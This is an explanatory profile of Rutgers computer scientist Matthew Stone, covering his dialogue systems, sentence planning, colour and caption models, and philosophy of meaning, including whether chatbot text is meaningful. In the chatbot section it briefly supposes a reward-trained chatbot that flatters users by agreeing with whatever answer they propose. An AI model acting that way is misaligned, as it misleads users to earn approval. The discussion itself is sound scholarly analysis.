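# Matthew Stone, Rutgers computer scientist of dialogue, meaning and chatbots

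## Who is Matthew Stone, and what does he study?

Matthew Stone is a computer scientist at Rutgers University in New Jersey who studies how people hold conversations and what a program would need to join in. Since the early 1990s he has helped build dialogue systems, which are programs that converse with people, and animated characters that gesture and move their faces as they talk. With the philosopher Ernie Lepore he wrote *Imagination and Convention*, a book about how much of what people communicate comes from the rules of their language and how much from a listener's guesses about the speaker. He also works with humanities scholars at Rutgers on what is wrong with the design of chatbots.

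Matthew Stone is Distinguished Professor of Computer Science, a joint faculty member in the Center for Cognitive Science, and Dean of Mathematical and Physical Sciences, according to his Rutgers University profile.

### Career

Stone came to computer science from cognitive and linguistic sciences, in which he earned a bachelor's degree (ScB) from Brown University in 1992. That autumn he moved to the University of Pennsylvania, first as a National Science Foundation fellow in the department of computer and information science and then, from 1995, as a fellow of Penn's Institute for Research in Cognitive Science. He received his doctorate in 1998 under the computational linguist Mark Steedman, with the thesis *Modality in Dialogue: Planning, Pragmatics and Computation*. (Modality here means talk and reasoning about what is possible, necessary or known, rather than what is simply true.) These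 dates, and the others up to 2006, come from Stone's own list of posts at Rutgers University.

Penn was a good place to meet people with the same interests. Stone and Levison (1995) edited *CLiFF Notes*, the yearly report of the university's language and computation laboratory, whose projects ranged from grammar and intonation to a program that advised trauma surgeons. Steedman, Bonnie Webber, Aravind Joshi, Martha Palmer and Christine Doran all contributed abstracts and have also written papers with Stone.

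Stone was a postdoctoral fellow at the Rutgers Center for Cognitive Science in 1998–99. He became an assistant professor of computer science at Rutgers in autumn 1999 and an associate professor in 2005, and has stayed there. He spent the 2005–06 academic year at the University of Edinburgh as a Leverhulme Trust visiting fellow. He has also held a visiting position at the Universität Potsdam, according to the Helix Center's *Matthew Stone* page, which gives no date.

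The year he became a full professor is not on record either. The Helix Center still listed him as an associate professor for a roundtable in February 2014, so the promotion probably came later. Rutgers University's *Matthew Stone* staff page links to a departmental news item headlined "Nguyen and Stone promoted", but the item does not include the year.

Stone chaired the computer science department from 2019 to 2023, according to the RAD Collaboratory, Rutgers's body for artificial intelligence and data science. At other times he was interim chair and director of the graduate program, and he helped set up the university's certificate, major and minor in data science. An older edition of Rutgers's *Staff Directory* lists him as associate dean of mathematical and physical sciences under Thu Nguyen, another computer scientist. He has since taken over as dean, though Rutgers does not give the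 date. The dean oversees teaching and works with department chairs on hiring and promotion, in a division that includes chemistry, physics, mathematics and computing.

### What a speaker has to know and do

Nearly everything Stone has written, including the papers on hand gestures and picture captions, deals in some way with what a speaker, human or machine, must know and do to contribute to a conversation.

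In *Knowledge Representation for Language*, a research statement from autumn 2002, Stone said his ultimate goal was a program that could follow ordinary spoken conversation and contribute to it. He singled out reference, which such programs handled badly and people hardly notice themselves doing. Reference is the relation between an expression and the thing it picks out. When a householder sends a plumber to the cellar to shut "the valve with the red handle", the plumber has to identify one valve among several from those words. The householder needs some idea of what the plumber will see there and what else might fit the description. Stone wanted programs to handle a harder case, which he considered both common and useful, where the program and its user are strangers and neither has encountered the objects before.

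Pronouns cause the same problem on a smaller scale. In the Penn report that Stone co-edited, Breck Baldwin discussed a sentence in which Earl and Ted are working together when "he" falls into the threshing machine, and "he" could be either man. Many programs of the time ranked the candidates by prominence and chose the best match, so they always produced an answer. Baldwin's method allowed ties, so a program could detect that it lacked the information to choose, then wait for more or try another strategy. Stone's later work on programs that ask their users for clarification starts from a similar problem.

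All of this falls within pragmatics, the study of how context and speakers' purposes affect what an utterance conveys. "I've eaten" turns down an invitation to dinner, but it is a warning when a patient says it on the way into surgery. In pragmatics, Stone started from the work of the philosopher H. P. Grice, who treated talk as something people do with a particular kind of purpose, a communicative intention. This is an intention to affect an audience by having them recognise that very intention. A guest who yawns theatrically, and means the host to see that the yawn is theatrical, is telling the host that it is late, while a guest who cannot help yawning may only let the host know it.

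Grice distinguishes two things that people usually conflate under the word "meaning". Linguistic meaning is what the words mean by the conventions of the language, regardless of what the speaker had in mind. Speaker meaning is what a person means by an utterance on a particular occasion. The English sentence "It's cold in here" is about temperature, but someone who says it while looking at an open window may mean that somebody should shut the window.

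In 2002 Stone put heavy emphasis on the speaker's intention, writing that understanding language is "no more and no less than recognizing the intention behind another agent's actions". He later returned to this strong claim, and one of his papers with Lepore, from 2016, has "the Limits of Pragmatics" in its title. But the claim gave him something to program. An early research page at Rutgers University describes natural language generation, the production of sentences by a program, as constructing a communicative intention and then making it manifest. On this view, the program starts with an intended effect on the listener and looks for words that will let the listener work out what that effect is.

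But people form such intentions without knowing everything they need to know. Two friends can agree to enter a building "by whichever door is open" before either has seen it. Logics of knowledge, which add a symbol K for "the agent knows that" to ordinary logic, can describe this situation. The formula K∃x Open(x) means that the agent knows some door is open, while ∃x K Open(x) means that there is a particular door the agent knows to be open. To walk in, the agent needs the knowledge described by the second formula. The friends' agreement is still reasonable because they already know that they will be able to tell which door is open once they arrive.

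In conversation, people often make arrangements like this, agreeing on decisions that nobody can make yet. Stone wrote that artificial intelligence research had typically handled them with complex descriptions of actions and plans. He replaced these with inferences about what each agent knows at each point, and he proved results on how a computer could search for such inferences efficiently. The papers date from 1998 onwards, the year of his thesis, whose title names the same topics. The approach also appealed to him because it isn't limited to words and can apply to gestures such as pointing, which can convey a communicative intention just as a sentence can.

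### How one sentence hangs on another

Speakers also have to fit what they say to what has come before. Much of Stone's early work concerns the small words "or", "must", "would", "then" and "otherwise", which depend on context for their meaning. A driver who hears "Take the first exit; otherwise you'll end up on the bridge" has to work out that "otherwise" means "if you don't take the exit". His 2002 statement describes two devices for handling this dependence. An anaphor is an expression that takes its value from something already prominent in the conversation, as "she" usually does. A presupposition is a condition that the context has to satisfy before the utterance makes sense, as "Jane has stopped smoking" requires that Jane used to smoke.

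Often no word marks the connection. The computational linguist Jerry Hobbs gave the standard illustration, a pair of two-sentence stories. In both, John took a train to Istanbul. In the first he has family there, and in the second he likes spinach. Readers of the first story take the family as the reason for the trip. Readers of the second look for a way spinach could be the reason (is Istanbul famous for it?) and feel that something is missing if they don't find one. Both stories are equally grammatical. They differ in their coherence relation, the link between parts of a discourse, such as explanation, result or parallel. The relation in the first story is explanation, while readers can't easily find one in the second.

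Coherence relations matter to Stone for both computing and philosophy. If listeners routinely use them to work out what a speaker means, people may still not understand a program that strings together true and grammatical sentences. A philosopher can also ask whether listeners infer that John went to see the family by guessing what the speaker has in mind, or whether the conventions of discourse supply that inference. Stone and Lepore's theory of meaning depends largely on the answer.

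### Meaning as something to design for

A few years later Stone had the same goal but a different approach. In an undated research statement at Rutgers University, which cites papers from as late as 2005, he proposed to treat meaningfulness as an explicit design goal. "Meaning is not a module", he wrote: an engineer cannot make a program's words mean something by adding a single component. He drew on the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, whose work in the early 1970s had tied meaning to a speaker's surroundings and community as well as to what is in the speaker's head. In Putnam's well-known example, a person who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms with the word "elm", because other speakers can tell them apart.

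Stone concluded from this that a machine must meet two requirements. First, its internal symbols must connect with what they are supposed to be about, which the field calls grounding. A symbol for red, for example, must correspond in some way to red things in front of a camera. Second, the machine must make each utterance with a recognisable intention to change the context it shares with its partner, for instance by adding a fact that both can now take for granted.

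Stone hoped to one day defend the claim that "our systems mean what they say". In 2003, he and his Rutgers colleague Doug DeCarlo had published "Crafting the Illusion of Meaning", a paper on animated characters that spoke by filling in prepared templates.

### The people he has worked with

Stone has many co-authors from several disciplines. This is partly deliberate, as the 2002 statement calls for young researchers who can read across computing, linguistics, psychology and philosophy. Steedman has worked with him from the start. Both were on the team behind the animated characters of 1994, and they were still publishing together in 2020 and 2022, on how a computer can learn whether a verb describes a state or an event, and whether the event has a natural end.

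Justine Cassell led the 1994 project, and her work with Stone concerns how speech and gesture each convey part of a message. According to Rutgers University's list of Stone's projects, for a 2000 paper they and Hao Yan collected people's descriptions of houses, like those an estate agent might give, and used them to work out how a talking character should behave. DeCarlo brought expertise in computer graphics and worked with Stone on the faces and hands of such characters. Stone's first papers with Alex Lascarides, on the meaning of gestures, date from 2006, the year of his Edinburgh fellowship. The two tried to state formally what a hand movement contributes to meaning, as semantics does for sentences.

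Stone, Bonnie Webber, Joshi and Alistair Knott analysed how expressions such as "for example" and "otherwise" connect sentences to the surrounding text. Webber and Doran also helped develop SPUD, Stone's program for planning sentences.

Among the younger researchers, David DeVault worked with Stone on vagueness and ambiguity in dialogue; Rutgers University's *Publications* list for Stone shows their joint papers from 2003 to 2009. Brian McMahan worked on colour words, whose boundaries vary between speakers. According to IGERT's *Dialogue systems used in natural language interfaces*, McMahan was a trainee in a graduate program in perceptual science at Rutgers, and he and Stone built a system that learned when to speak and when to wait for the human.

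Malihe Alikhani was Stone's doctoral student. Stone chaired the committee for Alikhani's 2020 Rutgers dissertation on communication that combines language with images and gestures (Alikhani, 2025). Together they extended coherence relations from text to captions, recipes with photographs and the arrows in diagrams. The ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers in computational linguistics, lists nine items by the pair under *Matthew Stone*, more than he has with anyone else. Baber Khalid joined several of those projects and worked with Stone on how a system should ask for clarification. In 2025 Khalid, Stone and Denson George were looking for ways to combine explicit representations of meaning with planning, because they thought that dialogue systems built wholly on large language models (neural networks trained on vast amounts of text to predict and produce it) still had trouble looking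 ahead and keeping track of beliefs.

Stone has written with the philosophers Lepore and Una Stojnić about how expressions like "this" and "she" get their reference, including when nobody points at anything, and about how coherence relations connect what people say with what is going on around them. Lepore and Stone's book provoked enough argument that in 2016 they published replies to critics in three journals. Lauren Goodlad, a professor of English and comparative literature, chairs the steering committee of Critical AI, a Rutgers initiative on artificial intelligence that brings together humanities scholars and scientists. Rutgers University's *Steering Committee* page lists Stone as a member.

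## How do his conversational programs work?

Stone's first programs used rules that he and his colleagues wrote by hand. From about 2009, his programs increasingly learned from records of what people had said, although some kept a hand-written grammar.

### Two characters in a bank

*Animated Conversation*, a 1994 paper by Cassell, Pelachaud and colleagues, describes a program that generated a conversation between two characters without a script. It produced their words, intonation, gestures, gaze and most of their facial expressions. The dialogue is stilted. Gilbert, a bank teller, asks George, who wants fifty dollars, whether he has a blank check. George replies, "Yes, I have a blank check." Gilbert then asks whether he has an account for the check, and George replies that yes, he has an account for the check.

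The program started from a database of facts about how the world works and of each character's goals and beliefs, including beliefs about the other character. Two copies of the same program, with different knowledge, had to cooperate to get George the money. A planner produced the text and marked the words to stress. A speech synthesiser turned the text into sound, and the timing of each speech sound governed all the movements.

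The program chose hand gestures based on what was new in the conversation and whether a hand could depict it. For a new, concrete thing, it used a gesture that pictured the thing, so Gilbert sketches a rectangle in the air on "check". For the abstract "account", he forms a box with his hands. The program used pointing gestures for words for places, and a small up-and-down beat for "wait", which has no obvious shape. It timed the most energetic part of a picturing gesture to the main stress of the phrase. When two gestures came close together, it shortened the first. Gilbert makes a writing motion on "made out to you" and a pulling motion on "withdraw" one second later, and his hand does not fully rest in between.

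For each speech sound, the program checked who was talking and whether they had paused, then chose at random, using preset probabilities, whether a character would look at the other, look away or nod. If the speaker paused and looked over, the listener might nod a fifth of a second later.

Cassell and colleagues reported no test with viewers, and the animation did not run in real time. They also acknowledged that the characters had to announce every goal and every step. People skip steps that a listener can work out, but the planner couldn't make those inferences. Their work explored the link between speech and gesture, which earlier research on realistic animation had not. AAMAS (2017), a conference on autonomous agents, listed the paper as a winner of that year's award for influential papers.

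Ten years after the bank scene, Stone, DeCarlo and colleagues took the movements from people instead (*Speaking with hands*, 2004). Their method recombines pieces of recorded speech and captured motion from a database into new utterances. The character inherits a performer's timing and expressiveness, which are hard to write down as rules, but it can say only what can be assembled from the recordings.

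### Saying just enough

Gilbert and George say too much, a problem that Stone's sentence planner SPUD ("sentence planning using description") addresses by checking at every step what the listener could already work out. In *Microplanning with Communicative Intentions* (2003), Stone, Doran and colleagues tried it on aircraft maintenance instructions, such as "Slide coupling nut onto elbow to uncover fuel-line sealing ring".

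SPUD needs three inputs. The first is a list of facts that the sentence should convey. The second is a knowledge base, which separates what only the program knows from what it shares with the user. The third is a grammar in which every word comes with a small piece of sentence structure and a set of conditions on its use. "Slide", for instance, asserts that the listener is to move something along a path, and that this is the next step. It presupposes that the path starts where the object now is and runs along a surface. As a command, it also requires that the speaker be entitled to give the listener orders. (In this case the speaker was, because the maintenance instructions were military orders.)

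The program then repeatedly finds all the words or short phrases it could truthfully add to the unfinished sentence, ranks the results, and keeps the best one. The ranking favours additions that convey more of the required facts, leave fewer things the listener might mistake for the intended ones, and fill gaps in the grammar. The program stops when the sentence is grammatically complete, conveys all the required facts and refers unambiguously, or when no addition makes progress.

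In *Textual Economy Through Close Coupling of Syntax and Semantics* (1998), Stone and Webber showed the benefit of this approach with the command "Remove the rabbit from the hat". A small version of their scene has three rabbits and three hats. Rabbit A is in hat 1, rabbit B is in a bathtub, and rabbit C is loose. Hat 2 holds a flower and hat 3 is empty. The program's goal is for the listener to take rabbit A out of hat 1.

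Neither "the rabbit" nor "the hat" picks out one thing here, since each has three candidates. A program that described the two objects separately would need something like "the rabbit that is in a hat" and "the hat that has a rabbit in it". SPUD avoids this because "remove" already carries a useful condition: a thing can be removed only from a place where it now is. Counting only the hats and the bathtub as such places, the choices narrow like this:

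| Sentence so far | New condition | Pairs that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| Remove … | the thing starts out in the source | rabbit A and hat 1; rabbit B and bathtub; flower and hat 2 |
| Remove … from the hat | the source is a hat | rabbit A and hat 1; flower and hat 2 |
| Remove the rabbit from the hat | the thing is a rabbit | rabbit A and hat 1 |

One pair is left, so the program stops. If it had added "the rabbit" before "from the hat," it would have produced the same sentence, but the last wrong answer it ruled out would have been the bathtub instead of the flower. The verb specifies the action and also helps the listener identify what to act on.

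In symbols, the program keeps two formulas for the unfinished sentence: R, for what the sentence takes for granted, and N, for what it adds. If [c] means "speaker and listener share the knowledge that", and D is the set of things the listener might have in mind, the remaining candidates are

{a ∈ D : [c] R(a)}

and the sentence has conveyed a goal G, given the intended things e, once

[c] (N(e) → G)

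holds. The second test lets the program leave a fact out if the listener can infer it. Stone and Webber's example is "Hold the cup under the spigot to fill it with coffee". A cup has to be upright to fill, so once the purpose is in the sentence the program has no reason to add "upright". "To wash it" would license no such inference.

What a speaker can take for granted also depends on what the listener can see. Suppose the rabbit is already out, both people are looking at the result, and one asks what just happened. The other can now say "I have removed the rabbit from the hat" because the rabbit is *away* from the hat, provided only one rabbit in view could have come out of a hat. If the listener can't see the scene, the speaker has to say "a rabbit from a hat".

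Stone and Webber claimed only that a program could produce such economical descriptions. They did not measure its speed or compare it with rival methods. SPUD's search is greedy: it adds whatever looks best at each step and never reconsiders, so a poor early choice can spoil a sentence. Stone and colleagues accepted this in 2003 because a designer could prevent most trouble by writing the specifications carefully, which also made the program run better. In 2007 Stone and Alexander Koller recast the task as the kind of problem that general-purpose planning programs solve.

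Plurals were another difficulty. To say "the rabbits", a program must distinguish one set of things from all other sets, and ten rabbits alone form 1,023 sets. In 2000, Stone worked on a way to interpret plurals without listing all these sets, according to *Declarative Programming for Natural Language Generation*, Rutgers University's annotated list of SPUD papers.

SPUD's record of what each word was for could also have helped after it had produced a sentence. If a mechanic asked whether the ring to be uncovered was the one beneath the coupling nut, a program with that record could identify which description had caused the doubt. Stone and colleagues outlined this use in 2003 but had not yet built it. Stone and David DeVault worked on the listener's side of the problem. In *Learning to Interpret Utterances Using Dialogue History* (2009), they used the course of earlier conversations to teach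 a program to choose the right reading of an ambiguous utterance.

### Where does green stop?

In 2013, Brian McMahan and Stone applied machine learning to sentence planning. They had 24 human conversations about identifying objects, trained the planner on 23 and tested it on the other one. According to IGERT, the planner's descriptions and acknowledgements improved significantly. The sample was small, though, and the next project had over two million examples.

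It concerned colour words, which fit badly into a system like SPUD. A part either is a coupling nut or isn't, but people disagree about where green stops and blue starts, and the same person may call one patch "green" today and "teal" tomorrow. McMahan and Stone's Bayesian model of 2015 puts these two kinds of variation into separate terms. For a colour x and a word k,

P(k | x) ∝ α(k) × φ(k, x)

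The first term, α, is the word's availability, or how readily speakers use it when it applies. The second, φ, is the probability that the colour falls inside the word's boundaries. The model describes a colour by hue, saturation (how far it is from grey) and value (how light it is), and φ is the product of the probabilities that each of the three lies between a lower and an upper limit. The limits are uncertain, so φ is close to 1 near the middle of a word's range and falls gradually towards the edges.

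Suppose that for a certain patch "green" has a φ of 0.6 and an availability of 0.5, while "teal" has a φ of 0.9 and an availability of 0.1. The products are 0.30 and 0.09, so speakers will say "green" more than three times as often, even though "teal" is more likely to be correct. A program that only counted how often people used each word, without separating φ from availability, would wrongly rate "teal" as a poor description.

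The data came from an online survey by the web comic xkcd, which asked volunteers to name colours on their screens. Mochihashi (2015) gives the number of responses as 2,176,417 in *A Bayesian Model of Grounded Color Semantics*, a set of slides about the paper. McMahan and Stone used these responses to build a lexicon of 829 English colour descriptions, each with its own region of colour space. Their statistical evaluation supported the lexicon's accuracy.

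Mochihashi, a statistician, liked the motivation more than the method. In his slides, he asks why one would estimate boundaries when one could model the distribution of colours for each word directly. He suggests, half joking, that linguists have a weakness for thinking in categories. The complaint is fair as statistics, but boundaries are useful in conversation. To decide whether "the green one" is true of a patch, a program needs a criterion for what counts as green, as well as information about which greens people usually mention.

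A clearer weakness of the lexicon is that it treats each description as a unit, so it can't handle combinations that volunteers didn't type often enough. A later neural network could build descriptions it had never seen in training, and it predicted people's words better on several measures. It could also represent "greenish", which a single range of hues can't do because the word covers greenish yellows and greenish blues but not the plain green between them.

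Stone (2016), in *A Bayesian model of grounded color semantics*, wrote that this kind of work has a practical use because programs that connect words to experience can use language in powerful new ways. One such program plays a game in which a person describes one of several colour patches and the program must find it. Khalid, Alikhani and colleagues (2020), in *Discourse Coherence, Reference Grounding and Goal Oriented Dialogue*, gave it the colour lexicon, a hand-written grammar with weights estimated from 15,285 human utterances, and a strategy for asking clarification questions, learned by trial and error. In a companion paper, experiments with crowd workers showed that such questions focused on the missing information and helped more conversations succeed.

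### What a caption is for

In the colour game, words relate to what people see in only one way, by identifying a patch. Captions relate to pictures in more varied ways. Under a photograph of a dog on a beach, one person writes "A dog runs across wet sand" and another writes "First trip since the operation". Both are good captions, but a program that learns from a mixture of the two kinds may describe an operation that the picture doesn't show.

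Stone, Malihe Alikhani and others treated this as a matter of coherence, using the same sort of relation that links one sentence to the next. They began with recipes, and in *CITE*, Alikhani, Nag Chowdhury and colleagues (2019) asked crowd workers what readers had to infer to connect each cooking instruction with its photograph. In the same year, Alikhani and Stone compared the verbs in captions with those in texts that accompany images more loosely. Captions had a noticeably narrow range of verbs and tenses, so a program trained only on them gets a poor sample of how people talk about pictures.

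For a larger study, Alikhani, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-modal Coherence Modeling for Caption Generation*, annotated 10,000 publicly available pairs of images and captions. Their main labels were:

- *Visible*, where the text describes what the picture shows
- *Subjective*, where it gives a reaction, such as "What a good boy"
- *Action*, where it describes a process of which the picture catches one moment
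- *Story*, where it supplies background, such as the operation
- *Meta*, where it says how, when or where someone took the picture

They trained one program to predict the label and another to write captions of a requested kind. A newspaper could then ask for *Visible* captions to avoid invented background. The captions matched the requested purpose much more consistently, and their quality improved.

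Checking such captions automatically is hard, because most scoring methods ask how similar a caption is to one that a person wrote. "A dog runs across wet sand" scores badly against "First trip since the operation", though nothing is wrong with it. Inan, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *COSMic*, trained a scoring program that takes the coherence relation into account, and tested it on images from a different source from its training data. They compared its scores with human ratings using Kendall's correlation. This takes every pair of captions and counts how often the program and the people agree on which is better (C) and how often they disagree (D):

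τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

ignoring ties. A score of 1 means complete agreement on the order, and 0 means that agreements and disagreements cancel out. COSMic came closer to the human ratings than several other measures, including BLEURT and BERTScore, two widely used programs that also learned from data. The captions in the test came from systems designed around coherence relations, however, which is the setting where COSMic should do best.

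### Which words go together?

"Remove the rabbit from the hat" is ambiguous, but SPUD never had to resolve the ambiguity because it was producing the sentence. "From the hat" can modify "remove" and specify where to take the rabbit from, or it can modify "the rabbit" and specify which rabbit, the one in the hat rather than the one in the bathtub. Linguists call this prepositional phrase attachment. It has been difficult for parsing programs for decades because grammar allows both readings and the right one depends on the situation.

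In *Can LLMs Disambiguate Grounded Language?*, John Blackmore and Stone (2025) tested large language models on such phrases in grounded language, which is language about a particular scene. Their prompts let them compute a probability for each attachment rather than just collect the model's answer, and the results were promising. They also found that the predictions might improve with a measure of information structure, which is how a sentence separates what is already under discussion from what is new, and they looked at cases that required more context or knowledge of the world. Newer models have since replaced those available for the study, so it is weak evidence about what the best systems now get wrong.

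Even an old model can do well when the sentences stand alone. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) tested GPT-4, a 2023 model that OpenAI has since replaced, on 20 ambiguous sentences. GPT-4 attached 19 phrases correctly, while the Stanford parser, an established program, managed 10, no better than chance. With only 20 sentences, GPT-4's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 99%. It's also a little odd to call one answer correct when a sentence really is ambiguous. GPT-4 evidently picked the reading that most people would find more likely, which is useful, but a speaker in a room with three rabbits may mean the less likely one.

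That speaker would want the program to notice the problem and ask. Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?*, found that the language models they tested struggled to identify ambiguity unless prompted to look for it. Blackmore and Stone's use of probabilities suggests one remedy, since a program could ask for clarification whenever the two readings are nearly equally probable. This would work only if the model's probabilities were reliable.

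### What the rules guaranteed

When SPUD finished a sentence successfully, it had a proof that the description fitted only the intended things in the shared context, and a record of what each word contributed. If the listener picked up the wrong rabbit, a developer could find the mistake in the record, perhaps a reference to a hat that the listener couldn't see. The proof was only as reliable as the program's assumptions about what the listener knew, but anyone could inspect those assumptions. The colour model and the caption writers have a good chance of success but no such guarantee, and a large language model's answer comes with no comparable list of its assumptions.

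SPUD's drawback was that people had to write its grammar and knowledge base by hand. It could not use a word missing from the grammar or mention an object missing from the knowledge base, and nobody was going to write entries for every photograph on the web. Its yes-or-no conditions also didn't suit words like "teal". The learned systems handled both problems because they used examples people had already supplied, including millions for colour.

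Stone has recently been trying to regain some of the guarantees of a rule-based system without writing all the rules. In *Using MRS for Semantic Representation in Task-Oriented Dialogue*, George, Khalid and Stone (2025) convert a learned parser's output into logical formulas that a planning program could reason with. On cooking instructions, 94.1% of the relations they recovered, such as who does what to which ingredient, were consistent with the human annotation. Any plan built on a wrong relation would also be wrong, even if the planning program reasoned correctly from it.

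## Does language need a speaker's intentions to be meaningful?

When SPUD produced "Remove the rabbit from the hat", people had already chosen its goal and written its grammar, so the sentence got its meaning from them. A large language model has no list of facts to convey. If a user asks the chatbot Claude for the capital of Spain and it answers "Madrid is the capital of Spain", no engineer decided that those words should express that fact. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that the sentence is still true and has its ordinary meaning. Their reasons come mostly from a dispute about human speech.

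### What intentions are supposed to settle

Grice hoped to explain linguistic meaning in terms of speaker meaning, and later philosophers used intentions to explain other aspects of language. David Kaplan thought that a speaker's intentions determine which word they have uttered. English has two words spelled "racket", one for what a tennis player holds and one for a loud noise. On Kaplan's view, someone who reports "a weird racket in the closet" has used whichever word they intended. Kaplan also thought that intentions determine what "that" and "she" refer to, and that pointing only makes the intention visible.

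An example from Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, shows the appeal of this view. Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false, even though her words have an obvious true reading, so what she had in mind seems to matter.

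### Convention and imagination

In *Imagination and Convention* (2015), Lepore and Stone attribute much of what speakers convey to the rules of language. Clapp's review introduces the subject with the game of charades. Some signals are established, such as laying fingers on the forearm to show the number of syllables, while others are improvised, and a player who flails about to suggest drowning has to trust the others to work it out. Lepore and Stone think that ordinary talk relies on established signals far more than philosophers had supposed.

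Lepore and Stone summarised their argument in the Croatian Journal of Philosophy (2016). They say that English supplies two structures for "Can I have the French toast please?", one that only asks whether the speaker can have the toast and one that also expresses a preference for having it if the answer is yes. On this view, a waiter need not infer the request from a question about what is possible. Similarly, when someone says that oil prices doubled and demand plunged, the listener takes the plunge to have come second. On their account, the past tense works rather like "then plunged", taking its time from the preceding verb.

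Reasoning about the speaker still has a small role in the book. It helps a listener choose among readings that the grammar already provides, but it never adds content. In the book's account, metaphor works through imagination, by getting the listener to think of one thing as another. What the listener gains varies between people and can't be written down as a definite message. Esther Romero and Belén Soria object in the same journal that metaphors do convey definite contents, by giving words new meanings for the occasion.

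### Whom did Liz poke?

The most detailed test of the theory is its treatment of pronouns. In *Discourse and logical form* (2017), Stojnić, Stone and Lepore claim that nothing outside language determines what a pronoun refers to, even in part. One of their examples is "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", where the reference of "him" changes with the coherence relation between the clauses. If Liz was reacting to the tickling, the relation is Result and "him" is Phil. If the speaker is comparing two things that happened to Stanley, the relation is Parallel and "him" is Stanley.

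A follower of Grice can explain this without a special rule. A speaker who wants to compare what two people did to Stanley must mean Stanley by "him", and the listener can work that out. So Stojnić, Stone and Lepore turn to an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her."

People hear a mistake in this sentence, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her". Yet common sense favours Thatcher. She is the only woman mentioned, the remark would make sense, and English pronouns tend to refer to the subject of the previous clause. Stone and Stojnić add that the sentence still sounds wrong if the speaker explains at once that they meant Thatcher. If listeners were simply looking for the speaker's intention, they should have no trouble finding it. Stone and Stojnić think a convention explains the oddness better. Under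 Parallel, a pronoun in object position refers to the object of the previous clause. General knowledge about comparisons gives no reason for such a rule, and this arbitrariness is typical of conventions.

In their theory, a conversation has a running record, an idea they take from the philosopher David Lewis. The record includes a list of the people and things a pronoun could refer to, ranked by prominence, and each new piece of language can reorder it. After "Phil tickled Stanley", both men are on the list. The Result relation then moves Phil to the top, while the Parallel relation moves Stanley there, and "him" refers to the highest-ranked male. Grammatical role, intonation and pointing gestures also change the order.

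This short version of the rule does not fully explain the Thatcher result. If "her" picks out the highest-ranked woman, it should skip Reagan and refer to Thatcher. The clash arises only if Parallel requires "her" to refer to the object of the earlier clause, whatever its gender. Stone and Stojnić describe Parallel this way and leave the formal details to the 2017 paper.

Stress is a second complication. If the speaker stresses "*her*", the sentence becomes acceptable and can be about Thatcher. Stone and Stojnić reply that the speaker is then no longer drawing the same comparison, so the relation isn't Parallel. That may be right, but they need a way to identify the relation without first checking what the pronoun refers to. Otherwise no example could count against the rule.

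### Objections from the other side

Daniel Harris, a defender of intentions, argued in the 2016 journal issue that even if Lepore and Stone are right about many of their cases, their general conclusion does not follow. One can accept that there is a convention for ordering French toast and still think its purpose is to help listeners recognise what the speaker intends. The best reply uses cases where the conventional meaning differs from what the speaker intends. Stone and Stojnić imagine a doctor who points at Room 9 and says "She should receive her medication in two hours", unaware that the patients have swapped rooms. A nurse who treats the woman now in Room 9 can fairly claim to have followed the instruction.

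Stainton and Viger (2018), in *Two questions about interpretive effects*, would keep many of the book's observations but explain them within Relevance Theory, which gives listeners' inferences a much larger role in interpretation. The Thatcher sentence is awkward for their view, because a listener who is free to infer should reach the sensible reading. Lepore and Stone reverse the usual order of explanation for metaphor, arguing that the listener first thinks metaphorically and may learn something about the speaker's intentions as a side effect.

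*Discourse and method* attacks the claim about pronouns, arguing that the theory still relies on the world outside language, but less openly. Stojnić, Stone and Lepore had an answer for the obvious case, pointing. They treat pointing gestures as part of the language because the gestures and their meanings vary arbitrarily between languages. Georgi, in *Demonstratives, Gestures, and Logical Form*, finds weaknesses in Stojnić's arguments for building gestures into grammar. Even if the gesture is conventional, no convention determines which woman is standing where the finger points. The objection therefore weakens the claim that language alone settles reference. It gives much less support to the view that reference depends on the speaker's intentions, because the woman's position is not an intention.

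Other critics question how much of the ranking is conventional. Pagin, in *Linguistic Conventions or Open-Ended Reasoning*, gives a larger role to constraint satisfaction, in which an interpretation has to meet several demands at once. Kaufmann is not convinced that coherence relations act on pronouns directly. Sileo and Jaszczolt conclude that the grammatical and pragmatic camps are both partly right, which seems reasonable given the evidence so far. Babies point at things they want before they have words for them, which suggests that communication comes before convention. This is good evidence about where language comes from, but it doesn't show what gives an adult's sentence its content.

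### Three claims about chatbots

The 2026 paper takes this dispute to chatbots by way of three claims that cannot all be true:

1. Chatbot text is meaningful.
2. Text is meaningful only if its producer has communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Stone and Stojnić accept that a chatbot's answers have meaning, partly because critics can't call an answer false without assuming that it means something.

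They argue for the third claim from how developers train chatbots. A reward model, a program that predicts which replies human raters would prefer, scores pieces of text, and nothing makes it consistently favour one message over another. If a user asks "Which is right, P or Q? I think it's P", a flattering chatbot might say "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right, because "yes" scores well. Intentions also involve commitment. Someone who has decided to do something stops considering conflicting options, and it isn't clear that a system trained to maximise a score commits itself to anything. Finally, a communicative intention is directed at a particular audience, while the reward model reflects the average tastes of paid raters.

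Stone and Stojnić reject the second claim, and begin with slips of the tongue. A quiz contestant who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae says "Rats belong to the family Felidae". The contestant loses the point because the sentence is about rats and is false, even though the contestant never intended to use the word "rats".

Psychologists explain such slips by how people find words. Thinking of a dog activates the word "dog" in memory, and the activation spreads to related words such as "cat" and "bark". This process usually selects the right word, but sometimes it selects a related one, and the speaker says "tennis bat" instead of "tennis racket". Stojnić proposed in 2022 that the item selected determines which word the speaker has used. Two people use the same word when the items they select trace back, through chains of earlier speakers, to the same coining. The "racket"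 used in tennis and the "racket" that means noise are different words because the first comes through French from an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, and the second from a Middle English imitation of noise.

On this account too, Sita said something false, because she selected the animal word. Her intention and her selection agree, so we can tell which of them matters only from slips, where the two differ.

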